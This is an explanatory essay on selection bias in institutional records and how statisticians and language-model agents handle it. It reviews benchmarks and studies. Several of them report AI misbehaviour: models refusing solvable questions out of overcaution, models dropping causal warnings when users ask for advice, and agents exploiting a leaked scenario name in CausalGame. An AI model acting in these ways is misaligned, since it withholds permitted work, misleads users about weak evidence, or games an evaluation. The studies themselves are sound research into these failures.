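A more direct approach is to measure some of the cases that the records missed. In District A, 200 of 10,000 households have a theft on file. If interviewers choose 400 of the other 9,800 households at random and 33 report a theft, then between 740 and 1,270 households in the district probably had a theft, counting those on file. Four times as many interviews would halve the width of that range.

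That calculation assumes that everyone answers, remembers correctly and tells the truth. If 100 of the 400 households refuse and 25 of the other 300 report a theft, the share of the sample with a theft could be anywhere from 6 to 31 per cent, depending on how many of the households that refused had one. A survey can therefore have its own selection effect. The questions also affect the results, as the redesigned US crime survey showed, and a national survey may be too small to give separate figures for each neighbourhood. The Bogotá survey was unusual because it included enough residents for reporting rates to be estimated by district.

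Surveys can also show where in a process a disparity begins. Goncalves and colleagues cite national figures showing that Black people make up about 12 per cent of the US population and 12 per cent of people in police-initiated contacts, but 26 per cent of people arrested. Because the first two figures match, the disparity seems to arise mostly after the police make contact. But the contact figure comes from a survey and the arrest figure from the FBI, and many arrests begin with a victim's call, so the two figures do not cover the same encounters.

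In an audit, an organisation sends its own staff to check a sample of cases. Agostini and colleagues mention a 2015 study by O'Brien, Sampson and Winship, who sent researchers to record the condition of neighbourhoods instead of relying on residents' complaints. If the staff choose places at random, the results represent unreported problems as well as reported ones, but inspecting only places that already look suspicious repeats the original selection.

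An audit is harder when an outcome can be observed only after a particular decision. An inspector can check a street that nobody has complained about, but a court can learn how a detained defendant would behave only by releasing that person. A lender can approve a few applicants at random and accept the losses as the cost of the information. A hospital could offer a test to randomly chosen patients, though it would be wrong to do this with a risky procedure just to complete a dataset.

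### Expert opinions on outcomes nobody saw

In some cases nobody can measure the missing outcome. After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma, and doctors may withdraw a patient's life support because they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken up.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 such patients. The outcome was unknown for 1,429 of them (57 per cent), because doctors had limited treatment or something else, such as organ failure, had ended the attempt at recovery. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if life support had continued. They chose from seven answers, ranging from no chance to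 more likely than not.

A model that counts all these patients as failures learns when doctors give up as well as who can recover. Leaving them out of the evaluation hides how much models disagree about them. Shen and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy in ranking patients with known outcomes could give very different probabilities for the others. Training their own model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes.

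The experts' estimates help only if the experts know something about recovery that the model cannot learn from the known outcomes. They may not, because doctors learn about recovery from patients whose treatment continued. If doctors have always withdrawn care early from a certain type of patient, few experts will have seen such a patient recover, and the whole group may be too pessimistic. Adding more experts would not correct a shared error. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as imperfect information about the patients rather than as their true outcomes.

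### Language-model scores as shadow variables

A company may have no rating from a customer but still have the full transcript of their support chat. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) showed how a language model's assessment of such text can narrow the range of possible values for the average rating.

They use the assessment as a *weak shadow variable*. This is a measurement that is available for every case and, among cases with the same true outcome and recorded features, does not depend on whether anyone saw the outcome. With F for the measurement, Y for the outcome and X for the recorded features, the condition is

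P(F | Y, X, outcome seen) = P(F | Y, X, outcome missing).

Whether an outcome is missing can still depend on the outcome itself. For example, angry customers may be more likely to leave a rating than contented ones. The measurement can also be inaccurate, as long as it is inaccurate in the same way for both groups.

As an example, 1,000 customers contact a company and 400 say whether they were satisfied. Of these, 300 were satisfied and 100 were not. A language model reads all 1,000 transcripts and judges whether the problem was solved. Among customers who responded, it answers "solved" for 80 per cent of the satisfied ones and 20 per cent of the dissatisfied ones. Among the 600 who did not respond, it answers "solved" for 40 per cent. If s is the share of those 600 who were satisfied, the condition gives

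0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.4.

So s is one third, and 200 of the silent customers were satisfied. The overall satisfaction rate is 50 per cent, compared with 75 per cent among those who responded. Without the transcripts, the company could have known only that the overall rate was between 30 and 90 per cent. The language model was wrong about a fifth of the customers who responded, but the company could measure those errors and allow for them.

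With five possible ratings, a yes-or-no judgement no longer determines a single average rating. Ordinary shadow variables must be informative enough to determine one. Chen and colleagues drop that requirement, so they call their shadow variables weak. Their method finds the lowest and highest average ratings that fit both the observed ratings and the language model's assessments. Even random noise would meet the remaining condition, but it would not narrow the range.

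The researchers tested the method on 3,300 Chinese customer-service conversations from the online retailer JD.com. Independent readers had rated every conversation from 1 to 5, so the true average was known. The researchers had language models play customers with various personalities and estimate how likely each was to leave a rating, then used those probabilities to hide about half the ratings. Without the transcripts, the range for the average rating was 2.05 points wide. With language-model assessments, it was 0.23 points wide on average, and its midpoint was off by an average of 0.06 points.

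A narrower range is useful only if it contains the true value, which depends on whether the condition holds. In the example, the silent customers may have written shorter messages, so that the language model recognises only 60 per cent of the satisfied ones. The same 40 per cent of "solved" answers would then mean that half of the silent customers were satisfied, and the overall rate would be 60 per cent instead of 50. The company could not detect this error because it has no ratings from the silent customers.

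Chen and colleagues could check the condition in their experiment because they had all the ratings. Among conversations with the same rating, the chance that the customer responded differed by less than 4.5 percentage points on average across the language model's assessments. The differences were smaller when they asked the model to judge as a neutral auditor whether the problem was solved than when they asked it to imitate the customer. An imitation can reflect the customer's personality, which also affects whether the customer responds.

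The experiment may have been easier than real use. Language models simulated the customers' decisions to respond, and 91 per cent of the ratings were either 3 or 4. For real data, Chen and colleagues provide a version of the method that lets the odds of a missing rating vary with the assessment by up to a chosen factor. A larger factor gives a wider range, and the company has to choose the factor without seeing the missing ratings.

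## Whether language models notice that their data were selected

Bounds, repeat reports and random audits help only someone who suspects that the records are a selected sample. Organisations can now have language-model agents analyse such records. The agents receive a file and a question, and may not be told how the file was compiled. An agent that draws conclusions from the file as if it were a random sample commits *selection neglect*. People often make the same mistake, and experiments on them help show why.

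### How people read selected data

In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), the economist Benjamin Enke asked people to estimate an average using sources that selectively passed on numbers that fitted each person's first guess. Someone who sees 110, 130 and 150, and knows that the sources are holding back numbers below 100, should estimate less than 130. Many participants just averaged the numbers they saw. Enke's further tests suggested that many of them never thought of the missing numbers, and that this happened more often when the problem was harder to compute.

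Police officers could be better at this, since they work with incomplete crime reports every day. Victims in Colombia report only about 31 per cent of crimes, and in Bogotá people of high socioeconomic status are twice as likely to report a crime as people of low status. *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with senior officers of the Colombian police. In each round, an officer saw the number of crime reports from each of two imaginary neighbourhoods and the share of crimes that its residents report. The officer then said which neighbourhood had more crime, with an incentive to be right.

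Suppose neighbourhood 1 has 30 reports and a reporting rate of 60 per cent, and neighbourhood 2 has 20 reports and a rate of 25 per cent. The first then has 50 crimes and the second 80, so the neighbourhood with fewer reports has more crime.

Officers chose correctly 77 per cent of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41 per cent of the time, worse than chance, when it had less crime. By a rough calculation, they adjusted for reporting in about a third of these harder rounds. This assumes that they made other kinds of mistake equally often in both types of round. In the harder rounds, officers who always followed the raw reports would then have been right 23 per cent of the time, and officers who always adjusted would have been right 77 per cent of the time.

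When González and colleagues let officers choose which information to see, 36 per cent did not look at the reporting rates. Officers whose last job involved analysing crime reports were more likely to look. Others saw the rates but adjusted for them wrongly, or only some of the time. Making the rates more prominent did not help. Some officers also received advice from an algorithm that had already made the correction. Those who neglected selection often overrode the advice when it contradicted their own reading of the reports. These results come from a preliminary draft, so the figures may change.

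An agent could fail to consider selection, or consider it and still give the wrong answer.

### A game that shows only the survivors

The officers knew the reporting rates, but *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a harder problem, in which nobody explained how the data had been selected. The agent designs drones for missions in a dangerous canyon and chooses how much armour to put on each part, such as the engine, the wings and the antenna. In most versions of the game, it can first look at records of earlier flights, which cover only drones that came back. It can then fly 200 test drones in up to ten batches. After each batch it learns how many survived but sees damage only on the survivors. Finally, it submits one design, and its score is the percentage of 1,000 drones built to that design that survive.

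In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, and storms often destroy antennas. If the basic chance of detection is 20 per cent, the game's equations raise it to 95 per cent for a drone with an undamaged antenna and lower it to 6 per cent for one with a destroyed antenna.

Suppose the antenna broke on 500 of 1,000 earlier drones, and 450 of those drones came back. Of the other 500, only 200 came back. Among the 650 survivors on file, 69 per cent have a broken antenna. An agent that ignores the 350 lost drones may conclude that the antenna is a weak point and armour it, which gets more drones shot down. The best design leaves the antenna unarmoured, and about 82 per cent of drones built that way survive.

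The prompts printed in the paper do not warn the agent that lost drones are missing from the history, and one prompt calls it "all flight history". Each entry records whether the drone survived, so a careful agent could notice that they all did, but it would be somewhat understandable for an agent to trust the description and miss this.

None of the 30 models came close to the best possible results, which range from 78 to 85 per cent survival depending on the scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average, 68.0 per cent. Submitting the starting design unchanged scored 49.0 per cent, and choosing armour at random scored 52.0 per cent. More reasoning made no consistent difference. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8 per cent at its ordinary setting and 65.4 per cent at its longest-reasoning setting.

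The averages understate how well the agents dealt with selection. They cover 14 scenarios, and in two Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 30 per cent. In both, conditions changed between the test flights and the final mission, so a design that did well in the tests could fail in the mission. Across the other twelve, the model averaged 74.4 per cent, just below the 75 per cent that counted as a win.

The same problem affects the main estimate of how much selection mattered. Chen and colleagues report average survival of 63.8 per cent with selection and 72.5 per cent without it, a difference of 8.7 percentage points. But twelve scenarios involve selection, including the two with changing conditions, and only two do not. Comparing scenarios that are otherwise alike gives a smaller effect. The table shows averages for nine of the highest-scoring models.

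| Flight history given to the agent | Antenna scenarios | Deployment zone scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors only | 74.3% | 67.3% |
| Balanced sample | 76.4% | 71.4% |
| None | 74.5% | 68.4% |

In the deployment zone scenarios, the danger is electromagnetic interference, which the agent does not see at first. Drones that fly low are lost more often, but only because the interference is stronger where they fly. In both families, removing selection raised survival by only about 2 to 4 points. The models also did about as well with no history as with a history of survivors. With only three attempts per model and scenario, differences of a point or two could be chance. Still, the pattern suggests that these agents learned mostly from their own test flights, which showed how many drones had been lost. An agent that has only an old file and cannot experiment would not have that protection.

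The agents' explanations were much worse than their designs. Each agent wrote a report on why its design should work, and other language models graded the reports. Only 5 to 7 per cent of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. The graders agreed only moderately on these scores, but even most sessions with good designs scored badly. Many agents had found their designs by trial and error.

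Trial and error can also produce a selection effect. Suppose an agent tests ten designs on 20 drones each, and every design has a true survival rate of 70 per cent. By luck alone, the best batch will have a survival rate of about 85 per cent on average. An agent that takes this as the design's true rate will overestimate it by about 15 points. Chen and colleagues found something similar among agents whose test flights had shown survival of 75 to 85 per cent. The final fleet's survival rate was on average 3 points higher than in the tests if the agents' reports explained the mechanism, and 4.5 points lower if they did not.

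Some agents could apparently use the mechanism once they had a clue to it. A software fault revealed the internal names of the scenarios, which included phrases such as "antenna trap". In trials where agents repeated the name in their reports, average survival was 18.5 points higher than after the researchers fixed the fault. These trials are not a random sample, since an agent that noticed the name may have been doing well for other reasons. The main results come from runs without the leak.

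### Questions the data cannot answer

Many agents cannot run experiments and must work with the data they receive. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives each agent a story, usually a dataset, and a question such as how much a treatment changes an outcome. For some questions the correct response is to abstain, because the data do not determine the answer. A hidden causal model generates the data, so the researchers know the true effect and whether it can be worked out from what the agent receives.

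In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their fields, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water passes through the soil affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. A comparison of irrigated and dry fields therefore mixes the effect of irrigation with that of the soil. Under the benchmark's rules, the average effect of irrigation on erosion is not identified.

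The subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, so an economist could argue that it could play the same role as the lender's monthly budget in Heckman's model. But using it to calculate the average effect requires a further assumption, for example that irrigation has the same effect on every field. The benchmark does not include that assumption, so an agent that answers gets no credit.

For an unanswerable question, the agent scores 1 if it abstains and 0 if it gives any answer. Abstaining from an answerable question also scores 0. If the question asks for something like the direction of an effect, the answer is simply right or wrong. For a numerical estimate, the penalty is the size of the error divided by 1 plus the size of the true effect. For a 95 per cent range, the penalty before the same division is

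width of the range + 40 × distance by which the range misses the true value.

If the true effect is 2, a range from 1 to 3 has a penalty of 2, while a range from 1 to 1.9 has a penalty of 0.9 + 40 × 0.1 = 4.9. An agent is therefore penalized more for overconfidence than for a somewhat wide range. The overall score combines these results, and lower is better.

Leban and colleagues tested twelve models, three times each, on two exams. The first has 100 questions, chosen to resemble the mix in published research, and the second has 200 harder ones. GPT-6 Astra did best on the first exam, scoring 0.21 compared with 0.27 for the runner-up, GLM 5.3 (lower is better). Its main advantage was abstaining on the right questions.

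The table gives results for six of the models. The middle column covers answerable questions with a right-or-wrong answer. The last two columns show how often the model's decision was correct on questions that were unanswerable or that it declined to answer.

| Model | Right answers, realistic exam | Right decisions on abstaining, realistic exam | Right decisions on abstaining, hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|
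| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 96% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 60% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 52% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 48% | 83% |
| GLM 5.3 | 96% | 46% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 96% | 34% | 49% |

On the realistic exam, several models answered almost every answerable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. Claude Fable 5.1's score for right answers is lower partly because its provider's safety system blocked some tasks. The exam had only 16 unanswerable questions of this kind, so a few more correct abstentions would noticeably change a model's percentage.

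When tasks asked only for a diagram of what causes what, the models got it exactly right in 606 of 612 attempts, so misreading the stories does not explain their failures. They could recognise that a hidden cause was present and still estimate an effect that it made impossible to determine. A variable like the subsidy usually led them into this mistake. On hard-exam questions with this structure, the share of correct responses ranged from 30 to 100 per cent. On another unanswerable structure, ten of the twelve models were right more than 92 per cent of the time.

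Greater caution alone would not solve this. In some problems with a hidden cause, an analyst can still work out the effect because the data include an intermediate step that carries all of it. For example, a training course might raise sales only by increasing the number of calls people make. If the unmeasured differences between people do not directly affect the number of calls, an analyst can estimate how the course changes calls and how calls change sales, then combine the two. On 30 such problems in the hard exam, the models averaged 41 per cent on the questions marked right or wrong, because many refused to answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 87 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 16 per cent.

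GPT-6 Astra came only fourth on the hard exam, although it made the best decisions about abstaining. Many of the exam's datasets had several noisy measurements in place of important variables, and Astra's ranges for the effects were often too narrow. All twelve models' 95 per cent ranges contained the truth less than 95 per cent of the time, and about three quarters of the misses were ranges centred near the right value but too narrow to include it. An agent can thus judge well whether a question has an answer and still misjudge how accurate its answer is.

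The unanswerable questions in *CausalDS* come from hidden causes, not from the way cases enter the records. In the irrigation story, the soil is unmeasured, but whether a field appears in the data does not depend on its erosion. A model that abstains correctly there may still overlook the thefts missing from a police file. The stories also describe the causal relationships, including the hidden cause, while someone who receives an export from a claims database often has no such description.

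The benchmark itself contains one selected sample. When a dataset contains noisy measurements, the agent also receives a small set of rows with the true values, so it can learn how the two are related. The researchers chose these rows to cover the full range of each variable evenly. This makes the rows good for learning about the measurements but poor for learning how the variables relate to each other, because correlations between variables are only about a quarter to a third as strong in these rows as in the population. An agent that estimated an effect directly from these rows could therefore underestimate it.

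GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are no longer their makers' newest models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. These newer models may do better on the two exams.

### When the user asks for advice

*CausalDS* lets agents abstain and rewards them for doing so, but a manager who asks for a plan usually doesn't do either. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether models warn users about weak evidence when the users want practical help.

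The study used six invented business scenarios, each with a correlation that did not establish a cause. In one, firms that had adopted AI cut their labour costs by an average of 15 per cent. The adopters may differ from other firms in size and industry, so other firms may not get the same result. Four models received two versions of each scenario. One asked them to examine the data academically from the perspective of causal relationships, and the other asked for management advice. Each model answered each version ten times, for 480 answers in total.

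A language model graded the answers from 0 to 3. An answer counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific alternative explanation, such as reverse causation. Okumura graded 50 of the answers without seeing the model's grades, and the two sets of grades agreed for 90 per cent of those answers.

| Model | Cautious answers, academic request | Cautious answers, request for advice | Recovered after a reminder |
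|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 71% |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the models gave advice and then received a reminder: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." It shows how many incautious answers became cautious. The reminder did not mention selection, missing firms or any other specific problem, so the models must have been able to identify such problems themselves.

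The advice varied greatly with the wording of the request. Almost all of the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which a company asked how it should judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five, the request was for a proposal or for help explaining a decision, and only 1 of 200 answers was cautious. None of the 40 answers about labour costs was cautious. Okumura noticed this difference only after seeing the results, and because only one scenario used an open question, something about it other than the wording could explain the difference.

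The study is weaker evidence that practical requests themselves make models less cautious, because only the academic request included an instruction to think about causal relationships. A third version that asked for advice and also mentioned causation would have helped to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of asking for advice. For most of the models, the researcher also limited answers to about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words), which may have left less room for warnings in answers that had to include a plan. Whatever the explanation, a user who asks for a plan in ordinary language faces the same practical problem.

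A reminder may also make models cautious when they don't need to be. The evidence was too weak in all six scenarios, so a model that responded to every reminder with a list of possible biases would have scored perfectly. The study would have needed some scenarios with sound evidence, such as a randomised trial, to show whether the models could distinguish it from weak evidence. Models can be too cautious, as some were in *CausalDS* when they refused to answer solvable questions.

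### Testing models on crime records

None of these three studies gave a model a file of arrests, insurance claims or complaints with a known recording rate. Their tasks, which involved drones, irrigation and office software, test related skills, but models may perform differently on police data. A model might do better if it has read a lot about unreported crime, or worse if it has learned from news stories and official reports that treat recorded crime as if it were all crime. Leban and colleagues describe another benchmark, *CausalPitfalls*, that covers selection bias and several other classic statistical problems.

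The Colombian officers' task would be easy to adapt for language models. A researcher could give a model the crime reports and reporting rates for two neighbourhoods and compare its choices with the officers'. A second version could put the rates in a separate file to test whether the model opens it. A third could leave the rates out and test whether the model asks for them or says that the counts alone are not enough to decide. Each version would need some cases in which the reporting rates are equal, so that a model could not do well by always choosing the neighbourhood with fewer reports.

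Researchers who use language models to study crime can also neglect selection when they choose what to test the models against. *CrimeMind* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulates crime in four large US cities, with language models playing potential offenders. Residents, offenders and police officers move among small census areas. When an offender might commit a crime, the model receives information about that person's motives and past behaviour, the possible victims and police nearby, and the surroundings. It then decides whether the offender commits the crime and gives a reason for its decision.

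The information about the surroundings includes census data and Google Street View images. A second model uses the images to rate how safe each place seems. Zeng and colleagues adjusted its instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of a small group of people, which raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.79.

The researchers evaluated the simulation by comparing its crimes with those in the cities' public crime data, which they treated as the truth. One measure counts how many areas in the top fifth for recorded crime also rank among the worst in the simulation. By their measures, the simulation beat the strongest earlier method by up to 24 per cent.

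The comparison scales simulated and recorded crimes to the same total, so only differences between areas in the share of crime recorded can distort it. In the Bogotá survey, Usaquén had more victims than Kennedy, but Kennedy had more victims who told the police. A simulation that correctly placed more crime in Usaquén would therefore match police data less well than one that wrongly placed more in Kennedy. If researchers kept whichever version of the simulated offenders best matched police data, they could end up with offenders who seem to prefer places where victims call the police. The reasons those offenders gave could still sound sensible, because a language model can explain choosing either area.

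*CrimeMind* is less exposed to this than a model trained directly on crime records. Its simulated offenders decide using census data, images and the language model's general knowledge, and its safety ratings come from people's impressions of streets. A mismatch between the simulation and the police data could even mean that an area has many unreported crimes, but it could equally be a mistake in the simulation, and there is no way to tell which from the police data.

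The difficulty grows when researchers use the simulation to study policing, as Zeng and colleagues did when they simulated a plan to redistribute police officers in Dallas. In practice, moving officers into an area can reduce crime there while increasing the share of crime that enters the files. This may be why Jabri found more reports of gunfire in patrolled squares. Suppose an area has 100 crimes and the police record 30 of them. If extra patrols cut crime to 80 but raise the recording rate to 45 per cent, the files will contain 36 crimes. Checked against those files, a simulation that wrongly predicted a 20 per cent rise in crime would appear more accurate than one that correctly predicted a 20 per cent fall.

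## Whether training can teach a model what its records leave open

Better training can cure selection neglect only if it penalises a model for being too sure about events that nobody recorded. The usual methods compare a model only with its records, which don't reveal every mistake about events.

### Two histories behind the same records

District B has 400 recorded thefts. The police may have recorded 40 per cent of 1,000 thefts, or 80 per cent of 500. Suppose the yearly number of thefts follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean λ, and the police record each theft with probability p. The number of records also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean λp. That mean is 400 in both cases, so any given number of records is equally likely in either. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) deals with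 the same problem by using outside information about how often assaults happen and how often students report them.

The Poisson assumption matters a little. If there were exactly 1,000 thefts every year and each had a 40 per cent chance of being recorded, the yearly counts would have a standard deviation of about 15. With exactly 500 thefts and an 80 per cent chance, it would be about 9, so an analyst with many years of records could tell the two apart. But real theft numbers vary, and an analyst who doesn't know by how much can't use the spread this way. Infectious disease counts have more structure, because each week's cases depend on earlier ones. But *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) found that models with different reporting probabilities could still fit the counts almost equally well.

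A model that predicts 400 records a year from District B is well calibrated under either history, and a larger sample only makes that figure more precise. Developers also train several copies of a model from different random starting points and treat differences between their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. Ten copies trained on District B's files will all predict about 400 records, and more data will bring their predictions closer together.

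Copies with separate parts for the theft rate and the recording rate might give different results, as Weng and Engelhard's two-part models did from one run to the next. That would be a useful warning, but the size of the differences depends on the starting points and the training settings. If all ten copies happened to produce a recording rate of 80 per cent, the match would not be evidence that the rate is correct.

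Adding features doesn't solve the problem either. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) warns that its model can't determine by itself whether a feature affects the number of events or the share that people report. The paper suggests adding some counts known to be complete.

The same difficulty arises with selective labels. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any model in which outcomes are missing not at random, another model in which they are missing at random fits the observed data equally well. The two models make different predictions about the missing outcomes. The court's file was a simple case, because it was equally consistent with every possible rearrest rate among the detained defendants. An analyst may still find that a particular model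 with selection fits better than a particular model without it, but the theorem means that the better fit can't be evidence that selection depended on the outcome itself.

### Narrow intervals around a wrong answer

A study of simulated consumers shows how badly ordinary measures of uncertainty can fail. Companies now use language models to play customers and answer survey questions. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, examined when real people's answers can correct such a panel. In their set-up, a firm has a list of everyone it invited to a survey, a language model's prediction for each person, and real answers from those who responded. For each person invited, the firm calculates

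predicted answer + (real answer − predicted answer) ÷ chance of responding,

leaving out the second term for people who didn't respond, and then takes the average. The predicted answer here comes from a statistical model fitted to the respondents, which uses the language model's prediction as one of its inputs. If answers are missing at random, the average is about right as long as either the predictions or the chances of responding are right.

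Tigre and Souto tested this on two datasets that pair real people's answers with a language model's. One covers 2,286 Americans who rated the two main parties from 0 to 100 in 2016, and the other covers 2,058 people who answered questions about shopping and behavioural economics. They hid some of the real answers, calculated the corrected average and its 95 per cent interval, and repeated this 1,000 times for each row and each way of hiding answers. The missing-at-random column is for the stronger of their two versions.

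| What the survey measured | Intervals containing the truth, missing at random | Intervals containing the truth, missing not at random | Average error, missing not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of Democratic Party | 94.9% | 0.0% | 5.3 points |
| Rating of Republican Party | 96.1% | 0.4% | 5.7 points |
| Share who would buy a product | 96.7% | 4.2% | 1.8 percentage points |
| Behavioural economics score | 95.2% | 1.4% | 0.04 |

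In fully artificial data with answers missing not at random, at most 0.2 per cent of the intervals contained the true value, even when both statistical models had the correct form.

The intervals failed because they measure only how much the estimate would vary by chance. In the first row, the estimates had a standard deviation of about half a point, but their average was 5.3 points off. Inviting more people would have narrowed the intervals without reducing that error. The size of the error depends on how strongly the researchers made response depend on the answer, so the error in a real survey could be smaller.

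A safety check in the method did little to help. It withholds an estimate if anyone's calculated chance of responding falls below 0.1 per cent, since dividing by such a small number makes the result unstable. When answers were missing not at random, it withheld 84 of 4,000 estimates. Tigre and Souto therefore advise firms to collect better data or abandon the estimate unless they have good reason to believe answers are missing at random.

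### Training on simulated districts

A developer who can't observe the truth behind real records can simulate records for which the truth is known. Müller and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2022, the prior-data fitted network. The prior is a program the developer writes to generate random worlds. For each world, the program generates a dataset and stores the true answer to some question. A neural network learns to predict that answer from the dataset, as a probability distribution, by minimizing log loss. After training on many simulated datasets, the network can predict the answer for a real one immediately, without further training.

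Suppose the program invents districts. Each has either 500 or 1,000 thefts, and the police record either 40 or 80 per cent of them, with both values equally likely in each case. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the records match these percentages exactly.

| Thefts | Recording rate | Records |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 200 |
| 500 | 80% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 800 |

The network receives only the last column and predicts the first. Log loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. It learns to predict 500 thefts from 200 records and 1,000 thefts from 800 records. Among districts with 400 records, half have 500 thefts and half have 1,000, so it learns to give each number a probability of 50 per cent. It could not have learned this from real police files, because they never contain the true number of thefts.

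If the developer changes the program so that three quarters of the districts have the higher recording rate, the network will learn to assign a 75 per cent probability to 500 thefts when there are 400 records. District B's file is the same as before, so the change comes entirely from the developer. If the real recording rate is 20 per cent, District B has 2,000 thefts, but the network assigns no probability to that number because the program never produced it.

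Developers can put gaps into the simulated data too. *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness* (2026) trains a network on simulated tables with missing entries, so that its predictions allow for the values those entries might have had.

### A network that predicts bounds

Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, trained a network to output the lowest and highest possible average outcomes when there may be a hidden cause, like the unmeasured soil that affected both irrigation and erosion in *CausalDS*. The user chooses a number, Γ, that limits how strongly a hidden cause can be related to the treatment, which is irrigation in that example. Γ serves the same purpose as the assumption that detained defendants have at most three times the odds of rearrest. For any Γ, the data determine the two bounds.

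The difficulty was in producing the training targets. A simulated world has one hidden cause and one true effect, but the bounds depend on every other world that would have produced the same data. Javurek and colleagues therefore had a program search for the hidden cause that would make

average outcome − λ × strength of the hidden cause

as large as possible without changing the observed data. When λ is large, the search stays close to a world with no hidden influence. Lowering λ in 50 steps shows how the upper bound rises as the hidden cause is allowed to be stronger. A similar search gives the lower bound.

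They trained the main network on 10,000 simulated datasets of 1,024 people each. With two treatments and 50 values of λ, this gave just over a billion examples for each bound. Training took about 20 hours on one processor. They then tested the network on new simulated datasets for which a formula gives the true bounds. The network outputs a 90 per cent interval for each bound, to allow for the limited sample. These intervals contained the true upper bound 90.3 per cent of the time and the true lower bound 89.5 per cent.

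Javurek and colleagues chose not to train the network to give a probability distribution for the effect itself, because data can't show where in the range the effect lies and the shape of that distribution would have come only from the simulation. Their simulation still affects how well the network finds the bounds, and they tested it on datasets from the same kind of simulation.

### A network that predicts the spread of possible answers

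The network in Bellot and Dhir's *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) instead gives a distribution for the answer. They designed the simulation so that this distribution would cover the whole range of answers that the data allow.

To do this, the simulation must be able to produce every kind of hidden cause. That is possible when each recorded variable has only a few values. Suppose treatment and recovery are each recorded as yes or no. Some people would recover with or without the treatment, some would recover in neither case, some only with it, and some only without it. Each of these four types may or may not receive the treatment, which makes eight types. Any hidden cause, however complicated, has the same effect on the results as some mix of these eight.

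The program draws a random mix, and every mix has some chance of appearing. In larger systems, it also draws which variables affect which. It then generates a dataset and calculates the true answer, such as the share of people who would recover if everyone had the treatment. The network is trained to predict this single number from the dataset. Because different mixes can produce the same data but have different answers, the network learns to spread its prediction over all of those answers.

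Bellot and Dhir tested the network on systems with two yes-or-no variables and compared it with an older method that needs a new calculation for each dataset. The widths are averages over 100 runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| People in the dataset | Width of range, network | Width of range, older method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The network's coverage was 99 per cent with 10 people and 100 per cent with 50 or more. Forty times as much data barely narrowed its ranges, which is correct when most of the uncertainty comes from hidden causes. In a test with three variables, where the network had information on which could affect which, its 95 per cent intervals had coverage of 90 per cent with 10 people and 98.5 per cent with 400. These tests are much simpler than a real institution's files, which may have hundreds of variables, many of them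 amounts or dates.

Bellot and Dhir also prove that the data can't favour one value in the range over another. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each possible world by the probability that world gives to the data. Worlds that fit the data equally well give it the same probability, so their relative weights stay as they were in the simulation, however large the dataset.

As a result, only the full spread of the network's prediction matches the bounds. A narrower interval, such as the middle 95 per cent, also depends on how often the simulation produced each possible answer, just as the two analysts' intervals for the court depended on their priors. A user who saw only that interval could mistake the developer's opinion about which answers are likely for a finding.

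Neither network was trained on simulations of selective recording, since every person in the training data has a recorded outcome. Selective labels nevertheless have the same mathematical form as hidden causes. If release counts as the treatment, the court is asking what share of defendants would be rearrested if all were released. The known formula for the two-variable problem then gives the same bounds as before, 15 and 55 per cent. A similar network could therefore probably learn the court's problem from suitable simulations. Theft files are different because an unreported theft looks the same as no theft in the data, and both networks would handle the false zero as if it were a true one.

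### Simulating who gets recorded

Arruda, Chervet and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference*, simulate selection to train a neural network. Their program generates a whole population, then removes people or outcomes the way the real study would have missed them. The network receives only what is left and learns to estimate facts about the whole population. An earlier paper, *Robust Simulation-Based Inference under Missing Data via Neural Processes* (2025), also simulated gaps that were not random, by making a value's chance of going missing depend on its size.

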